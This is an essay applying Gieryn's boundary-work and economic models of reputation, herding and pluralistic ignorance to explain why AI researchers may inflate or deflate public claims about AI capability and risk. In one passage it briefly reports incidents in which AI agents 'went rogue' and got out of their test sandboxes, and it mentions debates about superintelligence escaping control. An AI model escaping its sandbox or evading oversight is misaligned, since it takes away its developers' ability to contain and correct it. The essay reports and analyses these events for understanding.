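# How researchers' pursuit of respectability shapes public claims about AI capability and risk

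## What boundary-work is and how it applies to claims about AI

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often speak in public about what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Governments, investors and ordinary readers can rarely check these statements, so they rely on what the experts seem to think. Colleagues, funders, employers and journalists also judge which experts count as serious scientists. This standing, or respectability, affects who gets a job, a grant or an interview. A researcher who wants to keep it may make stronger or weaker claims about AI than they believe.

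In an influential account, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term boundary-work for the ways scientists publicly distinguish science from non-science to gain or protect authority, resources and autonomy. His cases came from Victorian physics, Edinburgh phrenology and Cold War science policy. Applying the idea to AI requires first distinguishing the different ways a public claim about AI can go wrong.

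### Belief, evidence and public claim

Suppose a laboratory tests a new AI system on 200 software bugs. (The example is invented.) In 150 bugs from public projects, the system repairs 114. In 50 bugs from private code, which the system cannot have seen in training, it repairs 20. A researcher at the laboratory could describe the result in any of these ways:

- Inflated: "The system can now do a software engineer's job."
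- Accurate: "The system fixed about three quarters of the bugs in public code and two fifths of those in private code."
- Deflated: "The system only repeats code it has memorised."

The 20 repairs in private code are hard to reconcile with the deflated version. The 30 failures there are evidence against the inflated version, as is the fact that engineers do a lot besides fixing isolated bugs.

Inflating a claim means stating it more strongly than the speaker believes or than the evidence supports, and deflating it means stating it more weakly. A claim can meet one standard and fail the other. If the researcher privately expects the next version to replace most programmers, the sentence that accurately reports the test still understates what she believes. An enthusiast who sincerely believes the inflated sentence goes beyond the evidence without lying. Anyone with the test results can compare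 a claim with the evidence, but comparing it with the speaker's belief takes private letters, anonymous survey answers, or what people say after leaving a job.

Researchers can claim more in print than they privately believe without committing misconduct. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, discuss the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays were made of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. In a 1908 letter to *Nature* he wrote of "experimental proof" that gamma rays were material. In a private letter of 1910 he called his theory the best model anyone could devise at present and said he had "no right to claim more". Two years later an experiment with crystals ended the theory by showing that X-rays diffract, as waves do. Dang and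 Bright think Bragg still behaved properly, because a science does better over the long run when its members develop and defend unlikely hypotheses in front of peers who know how far to rely on a single paper.

Dang and Bright limit this licence to claims that scientists address to one another. Statements to policy-makers must meet a different standard, and a lay reader who took journal conclusions as settled advice would be badly misled. This division is hard to maintain in AI because a preprint or company blog post reaches specialists, investors and reporters at the same time. A legislator may then take a claim as a finding when specialists read it as a conjecture to attack.

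Capability claims, which concern what a system can do, also need separating from risk claims, which concern the harm that might follow. One person can inflate the first and deflate the second. A company selling the bug-fixing system, for example, has reason to talk up the repairs and to say little about how the same skill would help someone break into computer networks. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the company AMI Labs, played down both capability and risk in Seoul in October 2026. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for a Korean news site, he said that an AI takeover is science fiction and that present AI, outside mathematics and software, reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, plays down some risks and stresses others. In Marcus (2026), *No,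 Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and insists that AI is already doing real harm. These examples don't show that either man is insincere, but they do show that a single scale from optimist to pessimist would describe them poorly.

Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term has no scientifically grounded definition and that developers favour definitions of intelligence that suit their benchmarks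 or their sales. "AGI is five years away" can therefore be a fairly modest forecast or a very ambitious one, depending on the speaker's definition.

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. An AI winter is a period when the field loses funding and standing after failing to meet expectations. Winters have followed past AI booms, which gives researchers a reason to fear another. The collective signal is what an outsider would infer about AI capability and risk from everything the field's members say and don't say in public. It can mislead even when every speaker is truthful, for instance if the people with the most unusual views keep quiet.

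### Gieryn's account

Philosophers and sociologists long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the requirement that observation could in principle refute a scientific theory. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed instead to social norms such as organised scepticism. By the early 1980s, some scholars had given up the search. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that people still drew the line in practice: schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics, and editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Because jobs, money and authority depend on such decisions, demarcation is a practical problem for scientists, and Gieryn set out to study how they solve it.

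He defines boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science (to its practitioners, methods, knowledge, values or organisation) in order to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. The word "selected" is important because science has many real features, some of them in tension, and a scientist addressing the public has to choose which to mention.

John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, is the clearest case. Victorian Britain offered scientists few careers and little money. Tyndall wanted more of both, but the Church stood in his way. It influenced what schools and universities taught, and it claimed authority over natural events. The government asked for national prayers during a cattle plague in 1865 and a cholera epidemic in 1866, and clergymen credited the prayers when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid. Tyndall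 encouraged a test in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital and researchers would compare death rates before and after. Nobody ran the test, but the proposal caused a furious row.

Engineers and craftsmen had given Britain steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons believed they had done it without help from science. If that was true, there was little reason to pay for science. Tyndall had to explain why scientists deserved support that mechanics did not. The qualities he had used to distinguish scientists from the clergy were of limited use here, because mechanics had them too.

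| | Tyndall's science, set against religion | Tyndall's science, set against mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Practically useful; improves the nation's material condition | A form of culture and mental discipline that needs no practical use |
| Method | Experiment with observable facts | Theory about the unseen causes behind the facts |
| Attitude | Sceptical and unemotional, where religion is dogmatic | Devoted to knowledge for its own sake, where mechanics want profit |

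If Tyndall had praised science only for its usefulness, he would have strengthened the case of Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, who often argued that private industrialists could fund research and recover the cost from their profits. Praising "pure" science answered that argument, and it probably also appealed more to Oxford and Cambridge, which were educating a political and cultural elite. By 1914 public money for civil research had reached two million pounds a year. Gieryn says cautiously that Tyndall's ideology "seems to have improved the fortunes of science".

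Gieryn does not call Tyndall a hypocrite, because science really is both practical and pure, both empirical and theoretical. Earlier sociologists had explained professional ideologies either by strains (contradictory demands built into a social role) or by interests (the pursuit of money and power). Gieryn uses both. The strains within science give scientists several descriptions of it, each partly true, and their interests guide which one they choose.

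In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the rivals called themselves scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, that an organ's size measures its power, and that the bumps on a skull therefore reveal character. Their most vocal advocate in the city, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists of the medical school and their allies wanted to exclude him. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's hypothesis that the cerebellum controls sexual appetite and is larger in men, and found that the cerebellum is larger in women. Combe answered that Hamilton's measurements did not matter because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton also challenged him to name one practical anatomist willing to stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had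 already shown their contempt, and he invited his audiences to look at skulls and judge for themselves.

Both sides claimed to be more scientific. If Combe won, the anatomists stood to lose, among other things, their position as judges of claims about the brain and their peace with the Church, since phrenologists were explaining religious feeling by the size of an organ of "veneration". The anatomists prevailed. Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section on phrenology. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting the phrenologists into their field.

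Gieryn's last case was recent when he wrote. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from open American science, and in August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences responded in September. It described university research as basic knowledge, distinct from the know-how needed to build weapons, and attributed the leaks mainly to equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. It therefore recommended leaving the great majority of scientific communication unrestricted. In the same report, the panel told legislators that American technological leadership rests on science, and hinted that universities needed more money. The panel thus separated technology from science when discussing blame for the leaks, but credited science with technological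 progress when discussing funding. As with Tyndall, Gieryn finds an ambiguity that served two goals rather than an outright contradiction, because basic research does eventually contribute to technology.

Gieryn concludes from these cases that a profession is likely to turn to boundary-work when it wants to expand into territory that another group claims, as Tyndall did, or to monopolise authority by labelling rivals "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur", as the anatomists did. It is also likely to do so when it wants to protect its autonomy, which includes blaming outsiders for the consequences of its work, as the Academy's panel did. He adds that the same rhetorical style is useful in disputes between specialties and schools of thought within a science. Most quarrels about AI are disputes of this kind.

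In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) later extended the argument to cold fusion, social science and organic farming. He argues that the decisive moment comes after claims leave the laboratory, when people in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms use cultural "maps" of what counts as science to decide whom to believe. Across all the episodes, he finds no fixed criterion that separates science from non-science.

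### The same three uses in AI

The scientists Gieryn studied were describing science, but AI researchers mostly describe machines, so applying his theory to them requires a test for which statements count. A statement about AI is boundary-work when making it marks the speaker as a serious scientist or marks someone else as not one. Reporting a benchmark score alone does not do this, but saying that no serious engineer worries about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) presents the speaker as serious and those who worry as not.

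The most visible new boundary dispute in 2026 was over mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they define the primary goal of mathematics as understanding and call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for it, which makes AI's solutions peripheral. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, draws the boundary differently in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed, so building on machine-made, formally verified proofs is "an expansion of the mathematical toolkit". When he writes that the medallists' objections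 "will not age well", he claims authority over what counts as mathematics and casts the medallists as part of its past.

The other response came from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. It reads almost like an application of Gieryn, though Doğan does not mention him. Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that mathematical institutions have always rewarded output. Departments count papers, and postdocs' careers depend on their publication lists. He says it would be strange to build such a system over decades and then blame machines for being good at it. Mathematics has long been about both theorems and insight, but mathematicians gained a new reason to stress insight when machines began competing with them at proving theorems, much as engineers gave Tyndall a reason to stress theory.

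The exclusion of rivals is easiest to see in arguments about extinction. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) asked Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, about Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about existential risk. Jordan called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He said that many of the young people at such companies who discuss these dangers "aren't really engineers" and come from philosophy or the humanities. Like Hamilton's demand for one practical anatomist, this moved the question from whether the claim was true to the credentials of the people making it. Coxon's credentials were better than Jordan's description suggests. Marcus, who rejects the extinction scenario as firmly as Jordan does, notes that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

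People who warn about AI draw boundaries as well. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collects the labels that critics have attached to such warnings, among them "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious" and "Terminator-like fantasies". He in turn calls some opponents "deniers", on the model of climate change denial, and sorts others into "non-experts" and "wrong experts", by which he means accomplished AI researchers who do not work on safety. This last category is partly reasonable, because someone who builds image classifiers may not know much about controlling autonomous agents. But it also lets Yampolskiy discount most of the AI profession. When he refers to a scientific consensus on AI risk, he relies heavily on agreement within the AI safety community, so he, like his critics, is in effect asking for his own side's experts to judge the debate.

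One way scientists protect their autonomy is by blaming others for the harm their work causes. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed LeCun after a series of incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test systems. That explanation places the fault mainly with the people who built the sandboxes rather than with the technology. LeCun also argued that autumn against calls to slow AI development, the kind of outside control that Gieryn's scientists resisted.

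The explanation may still be at least partly right, because an agent cannot do harm outside its test environment without a way out. But the existence of a way out does not explain why the agent used it.

Journalists are also convenient to blame for exaggerated claims about AI. Marcus complains that the media too rarely distinguish what Coxon was in a position to know from what he was guessing. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, describes a shared worry among mathematicians that industry publicity, repeated uncritically by the mass media, distorts the image of their subject. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability without empirical or rigorous theoretical support, and it treats the research and development community as a key source of such claims. Reporters are wrong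 to repeat inflated press releases, but the laboratories that approved them share the blame.

### What the theory cannot settle

Analyzing a claim as boundary-work shows how it serves the person who makes it, but not whether it is true. The anatomists of Edinburgh protected their jobs by calling phrenology unscientific, and phrenology was wrong about skulls. Jordan's remark about engineers raises their standing, but that has no bearing on whether a superintelligence could escape human control. Gieryn likewise says that no one can accuse his own subjects of "bad faith", and that treating their descriptions as mere inventions for professional gain would assume a very gullible public and a very cynical profession.

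A further difficulty is that the theory fits too easily, because almost any public statement by a scientist serves some interest of the scientist's. A researcher who says AI is powerful can be read as expanding her territory, and one who says it is weak as guarding her reputation for sobriety. Since the theory explains inflated and deflated claims equally well, it cannot be used to determine which prevails. It is useful only for choosing which cases to examine, namely those where a speaker's audience, rival or employer changes. Somebody then has to compare the claims with the evidence and with what the speakers say in private.

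### Four hypotheses about the field as a whole

The field may, on balance, exaggerate in its claims about AI. The simplest reason is commercial. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, warns policy-makers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, according to The Next Web. If the field does exaggerate on balance, independent tests should usually show weaker performance than was announced, dated forecasts of new capabilities should usually prove too early, and researchers should make more modest claims in anonymous surveys than in public talks. The commercial argument is much stronger for capability than for risk, because a firm benefits directly from seeming to have a powerful product but only indirectly from seeming to have a lethal one.

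The opposite hypothesis, net deflation, is that researchers on balance understate AI capability and risk in public. Yampolskiy argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that AI is unsafe, and he compares them with the tobacco and oil companies. He also reports that some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they feared its effect on the field's funding. This is an anecdote, but it is relevant because it describes pressure on a particular publication. Net deflation predicts that researchers worry more in private than in public, perhaps because each wrongly supposes that colleagues are calm. It also predicts that systems reach milestones earlier than researchers publicly expected, and that people speak more freely about danger after they leave an employer or after an eminent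 colleague speaks out, even when no new evidence has appeared. Yampolskiy's argument from money has the opposite limitation to that of the Leiden mathematicians. It covers risk but barely addresses capability, which the same stock options reward people for exaggerating.

The two arguments from money suggest a mixed hypothesis, modelled on Tyndall, that researchers inflate claims for some audiences and subjects and deflate them for others. A company might make strong claims about capability to investors and mild claims about danger to regulators, while an academic might sound bolder in a grant application than in a seminar. The sociologist Steve Hoffman did ethnographic fieldwork in neighbouring AI laboratories and found that their members used distinct repertoires at the border between basic and applied science, which is at least the kind of flexibility the hypothesis requires. The mixed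 hypothesis predicts that the direction of the gap changes with the audience or subject, so the average over all statements could be near zero despite large distortions in both directions. It is also the easiest of the hypotheses to seem to confirm by picking quotations, since any large field will supply some of each kind. To be useful, it has to specify in advance which audience hears the inflated version.

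Finally, public statements may mostly reflect honest disagreement. AGI has no agreed definition, the evidence about future systems is thin, and specialists in different parts of AI see different things. If people mostly say what they think, their public and private statements should match, their views should stay the same when their audience or employer changes, and the field's errors should include both overestimates and underestimates. LeCun told an American business magazine and a meeting in Seoul much the same thing within two weeks, which mildly supports this reading. But he chairs a company, and he argues that AI needs an entirely new kind of system to understand the physical world. His stated beliefs match his interests, so these two statements cannot show which came first. A record of him expressing the same opinion before the company existed would be better evidence of sincerity.

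## Why a researcher might say more or less than they believe

Most AI researchers have less to gain from any single statement than a company chair does, but sociologists and economists have described several reasons researchers might still say something other than what they think. Some of these reasons explain exaggeration, others explain understatement, and several can lead to either, depending on what the audience already believes.

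### Promises that become obligations

Developers of a new technology need money before they have anything that works, so they raise it by describing what the technology will do. In *Artificial intelligence*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) used documents and 19 interviews with AI experts to examine how this happened in Germany. He argues that a promise must be general enough to interest companies, ministries and other researchers, and to give them a reason to coordinate. He adds that it must also connect with existing research, or people will dismiss it as the pipe dream of a few "technology freaks". A researcher looking for funds therefore has reason to make the most ambitious claim that still sounds respectable.

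The sociology of expectations is the study of the effects of such promises. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, followed a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the international race to build high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements. A later article he co-wrote, quoted in Nerlich (2017), describes expectations as attracting allies and "building mutually binding obligations and agendas".

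In a hypothetical case, the head of an AI laboratory tells a ministry that a computer could read X-rays as well as a radiologist within five years. The ministry sets up a programme with that goal, and laboratories abroad copy the target into their own grant applications. A year later, the laboratory has to report progress towards it. A doctoral student who doubts the target now depends on the programme for her salary, and the official who approved the money doesn't want to hear that it was wasted. Nobody has had to lie, but the laboratory head's guess is now a contractual milestone, and several people would be worse off if they admitted doubt.

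Hirsch-Kreinsen applies this theory to AI's booms and crises, drawing on van Lente's work and on *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). He argues that technical progress alone cannot explain why interest in AI kept returning after each disappointment, and that influential people with a stake in the technology revived that interest with new promises. This is good evidence that promises help to attract money, but much weaker evidence that the people who made them said more than they believed.

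In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made a harsher argument about what she called the AI timelines scam. She argued that donors and investors give more to people who say they are building AGI or making it safe when they believe it is near, so forecasts of early AGI could spread whether or not anyone had good evidence for them. This extends the commercial argument from capability to risk, since a group working to prevent a catastrophe can also raise money more easily when the catastrophe seems close. But a forecast that attracts money can still be right, and AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than many sceptics expected.

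Broken promises create the opposite pressure, to claim less. According to *A Sociology of Expectations*, failed expectations have in some cases severely damaged the credibility of whole professions, institutions and industries. The researcher who makes a promise gets the grant, but all her colleagues share the loss of trust if she fails. So they have a reason to discourage bold claims even when they suspect the claims are true.

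### Honest advisers who hold back

Even a researcher who cares only about good policy may not always tell the truth, as Morris (2001) proved in *Political Correctness*. In his model, an informed adviser and an uninformed decision maker want the same thing, but the decision maker suspects that the adviser might be biased, and the adviser wants him to listen to her in future. Morris's example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects.

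In an AI version of the model, a new system is either safe or dangerous, with equal odds, and an adviser's tests give the right answer 80% of the time. An official must choose a level of precaution between 0 and 1. His loss is (a − ω)², where a is the precaution he takes and ω is 1 if the system is dangerous and 0 if it is safe, so his best choice of a is the probability he assigns to danger. The adviser is either honest and shares the official's aims, or an alarmist who wants as much precaution as possible whatever the tests show. After the official acts, he learns whether the system was dangerous, and he and the adviser then face a second, unrelated decision.

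The second decision is the last one, so neither kind of adviser has a reputation left to protect. The honest adviser reports her tests and the alarmist says "dangerous". If the official hears "safe", he knows that the adviser is honest and puts the probability of danger at 20%. If he hears "dangerous", he puts it at

(1 − q + qγ) / (2 − q)

where q is the adviser's reputation (the probability, in the official's eyes, that she is honest) and γ is the accuracy of her tests. With γ at 80%, a warning from an adviser with a reputation of 50% moves him to 60%. If her reputation is 90%, the same warning moves him to about 75%. A good reputation is therefore valuable even to an adviser with no vanity at all, because it makes her warnings count.

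Now suppose the official expects both kinds of adviser to behave in the first decision as they do in the second. He starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest. If she warns him and the system turns out to be safe, her reputation falls to 17%. If she warns him and the system turns out to be dangerous, it still falls, to 44%, because an alarmist always warns, while an honest adviser misses a real danger one time in five. If she says "safe", her reputation rises to 100% even when she is wrong, because an alarmist would never say that.

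An honest adviser whose tests show danger therefore has a reason to say "safe", and she will do so if she expects later decisions to matter much more than this one. The official can work this out, so he learns less from hearing "safe", and a warning looks even more like the work of an alarmist. As warnings lose their effect, the alarmist has less reason to give them. Morris shows that when advisers care enough about reputation, this process ends with messages that carry no information, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. The honest adviser's information is then lost, even though she and the official both want it to reach him.

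In the model, concern for reputation also leads biased advisers to moderate their advice and lets decision makers learn whom to trust. Depending on the parameter values, these benefits can outweigh the loss of honest warnings.

The direction of the distortion depends on which bias the listener suspects. If the official feared that the adviser was secretly working for an AI company and would call any system safe, an honest adviser would, by the same reasoning, have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. A researcher might therefore understate risk to a minister who worries about alarmists and overstate it to an activist who worries about industry. This incentive arises when the suspected bias has a known direction, as an alarmist's does. Morris (1997), in an earlier version of the work, also considered a bad adviser who wants the opposite of what the decision maker wants and has no fixed preference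 for one answer. In that case, the honest adviser gains by telling the truth.

The 1997 paper also covers advisers whom listeners suspect of incompetence. Morris imagines a competent scientist who sees something very surprising in her laboratory. If she reports it, people may not take her later observations seriously, so she does better to establish herself with conservative findings first. Suppose, for illustration, that a startling effect is real in 2% of experiments, and that competent laboratories get the right answer 95% of the time and sloppy ones 70%. Competent laboratories will then find startling effects in about 7% of experiments and sloppy ones in about 31%, so reporting one makes a scientist look more likely to be sloppy. Waiting for the truth to come out doesn't help the competent scientist much either, because her finding has only a 28% chance of being real.

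This may be the most relevant of Morris's cases to claims about AI capability. When a researcher sees an early sign of an unexpected ability, her result is probably a mistake too, so she can keep quiet in good conscience. But if every laboratory reasons this way, outsiders will learn about real surprises late.

### Following colleagues

Researchers also hear one another's opinions before they give their own. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, studied managers who make investment decisions one after another and care how able the labour market thinks they are. Under some circumstances, managers copy earlier decisions and ignore substantial private information, which is rational for them but wasteful for society.

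In the lecture *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains that the reasoning starts from the assumption that able people observe parts of the same truth while others observe unrelated noise. Able people therefore tend to agree, even when bad luck makes them all wrong, so a manager looks stupid for failing alone but can share the blame for failing with others. In a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding in this model does not require able people's information to be correlated, except in degenerate cases. An adviser who wants to look accurate will tend to back whichever outcome seems likelier, and the first person's choice has already influenced that judgment. Herding should therefore be more common than the original argument implied.

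An AI forecaster who agrees with most of her colleagues that AGI is 40 years away will suffer little damage to her reputation if it arrives in five. She will suffer more if she breaks with them by predicting five years and it takes 40. During a boom, when everyone expects rapid progress, the same incentive leads cautious researchers to exaggerate how fast they think progress will be. Herding also makes agreement less informative than it looks. If nine researchers repeat the opinion of a tenth, an outsider may count ten independent judgements when there is only one.

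The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating one's real view because of social pressure. The pressure on each person depends on how many others are already speaking openly. For example, suppose ten researchers are all privately worried about AI. The first will say so even if nobody else does, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten speak. If the second researcher were slightly more timid and also waited for two, only the first would speak. The ten have the same worries in both cases, but an outsider would see ten worried researchers in the first case and only one in the second.

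Morris summarises an argument by Glenn Loury, another economist, for why such pressure can sustain itself. The people most loyal to a community's values are usually also the ones who most want to stay in good standing, and the community excludes people who say offensive things. Loyal members therefore avoid saying them, so listeners can reasonably infer that anyone who does is probably disloyal. Among AI researchers, the "offensive" statement might be that the field's work could kill everyone or, in some companies, that it won't amount to much.

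When researchers keep their worries to themselves, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks the others don't. Each researcher takes her colleagues' silence as evidence that they aren't worried, and they interpret her silence the same way.

### A worked example

A small model shows how these pressures could change what an outsider hears. It is an illustration and uses no real data. A researcher privately believes that the probability of an AI catastrophe is b. The respectable answer among the people listening is n. She reports a number r, and dislikes both misstating her belief and departing from the norm. Suppose she minimises

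(r − b)² + λ(r − n)²

where λ measures how much she cares about respectability. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = (b + λn) / (1 + λ)

If λ is 0, she says what she believes. If λ is 1, what she says is halfway between her belief and the norm, and as λ grows she comes closer to repeating the norm. The table shows five researchers with λ = 1, speaking to two audiences.

| Private belief | Report when the respectable answer is 1% | Report when the respectable answer is 50% |
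|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 25.5% |
| 5% | 3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 10.5% | 35% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 50% |
| **Mean: 17.2%** | **Mean: 9.1%** | **Mean: 33.6%** |

The researchers' average stated estimate falls by almost half in front of the sceptical audience and nearly doubles in front of the alarmed one, although their beliefs are the same in both cases. Their stated estimates are also closer together than their beliefs, so the field seems to agree more than it does.

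A listener who knows n and λ can undo the shift by calculating b = (1 + λ)r − λn. For the sceptical audience this is 2r − 1 in percentage points, which turns the reported mean of 9.1% back into 17.2%. Morris calls this version of political correctness innocuous because listeners can still recover the meaning when speakers change their words. Diplomats and readers of job references make similar corrections.

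In practice, though, listeners have to guess λ. If they guess 0.5, they will put the mean belief at about 13%, and if they guess 2, at about 25%. Reports are even harder to interpret when λ varies between researchers. A report of 5.5% could come from someone who believes 5.5% and doesn't care about respectability, someone who believes 10% and has a λ of 1, or someone who believes 28% and has a λ of 5.

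The formula also assumes that everyone speaks, but silence can distort the collective signal in either direction. Suppose the researchers are completely frank, but only the two who believe 1% and 50% speak. This is plausible because the first has a respectable view to defend and the second may think the stakes are too high to keep quiet. Journalists may also prefer guests who disagree. An outsider then sees a field split between the dismissive and the alarmed, with a mean of 25.5%, although three of the five researchers hold views in between. If the two most worried researchers kept quiet instead, the mean would be 5.3%.

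### Smoke without a fire alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how people respond to a possible danger when those around them seem calm. Students filled in a questionnaire while white smoke entered the room through a vent. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to do nothing. In five of eight groups made up of three real subjects, nobody reported it. If each of the three had been as likely to report the smoke as someone alone, at least one person would have done so in 98% of groups.

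Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, based a 2017 essay on this experiment. He argued that the students suffered from pluralistic ignorance. Each tried to look calm while checking the others' reactions, and the others looked calm because they were doing the same. A fire alarm gets people to leave, even though most alarms are false, because it creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows it. Yudkowsky concluded that "there's no fire alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argued that no event before AGI arrives will let everyone take it seriously without looking foolish.

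He gave several reasons why the signs would stay open to dispute. When a machine masters a task such as chess, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. Researchers judge how far away AGI is partly by whether they can see how to build it with present tools, and partly by how hard their own work feels. But work at the frontier always feels hard, and a technology can seem far off to its own inventors shortly before it works. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later.

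Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He took this as a sign that their confidence about AGI came from wanting to say the socially desirable thing, not from a model of future progress. He may be right, but the silence doesn't show that anyone on the panel privately thought AGI was near. People are often sincerely confident about vague matters but become careful when asked for a prediction that could embarrass them within two years.

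In a long reply, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts accepts that people act less on risks when others are watching, but disputes that only a fire alarm can free them to act (Grace, 2021). She notes that alarms often fail to get people to leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm sounded and the subject, sitting among actors, still stayed put. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in its restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms mostly work by waking people or alerting those who haven't noticed the fire. She thinks they also work through authority, as in a school where staying inside would mean a conflict with the people in charge, and by giving nervous people an impersonal reason to leave.

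All of these effects come in degrees, which is central to her argument. In her account, people normally raise an ambiguous danger cautiously. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something. If the others joke about it, the worry fades, but if one of them frowns and goes to look, the next person feels freer to sound more concerned. Each person who speaks up makes it a little less embarrassing for the next. She says that evidence that made it easier to voice concern about AI already existed in 2021. A worried person could point to a program that wrote code, or to a survey of machine-learning researchers, instead of relying on their own judgement alone. A group can therefore become much more accurate without any single event that changes everyone's mind at once.

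She supports this with risks that people acted on without an alarm:

- **Ozone.** In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that industrial chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. But the report existed only because a smaller group had already become worried.
- **Recombinant DNA.** Concern about experiments that combined genes from different organisms began with a few people and grew until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss it. Other scientists opposed them to the end.
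- **Climate change and Covid.** Large numbers of people took costly precautions although there was never anything close to universal agreement.

Even after Hiroshima, perhaps the closest thing to an alarm for nuclear weapons, Japan did not surrender before the US bombed Nagasaki three days later.

These cases refute the strong claim that groups stay paralysed until an alarm sounds, but they are weaker evidence on whether groups act in time. Grace had looked only briefly at some of them, and a list of remembered risks will tend to omit those that nobody acted on. The molecular biologists could also identify particular experiments they might stop, whereas researchers who worried about AGI in 2017 were worrying about a machine that did not exist. Grace says that the normal process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI, and that she expects the world to act too late.

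Her other objection is that something other than fear of looking afraid may have kept the students in their seats. A group that stays calm might be right, since three people have more evidence than one, and there was in fact no fire. In an earlier experiment by Latané and Darley, subjects heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. They were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though those others could not see what they did, so embarrassment is unlikely to explain the delay. Most of the students in the smoke-filled room said they had not thought there was a fire. They suggested steam, air conditioning and even a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly, and nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others.

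Grace also lists many situations that feel just as paralysing but involve no fear of danger, such as wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation or walking out of a room because banknotes are falling from the sky outside. One explanation she finds convincing is that leaving a group amounts to asking it to follow, which is a claim to status that the group can publicly reject. Someone who says "I'm going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person" admits to fear but gives up any claim to lead. Saying this should be harder than simply leaving if people are trying to hide their fear, but easier if they are worried about status. Grace's intuition is that it would be easier.

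She adds that many people express fears loudly and get credit for it. Once a worry becomes the mark of a political or social group, members may feel embarrassed if they don't share it. Overall, she guesses that the pressure against expressing fear is somewhat stronger than the pressure to express it, and that it is strongest before the first person speaks. If she is right, fear of embarrassment would explain deflation best when hardly anyone in a field is discussing a risk, and less well after the field has divided into camps.

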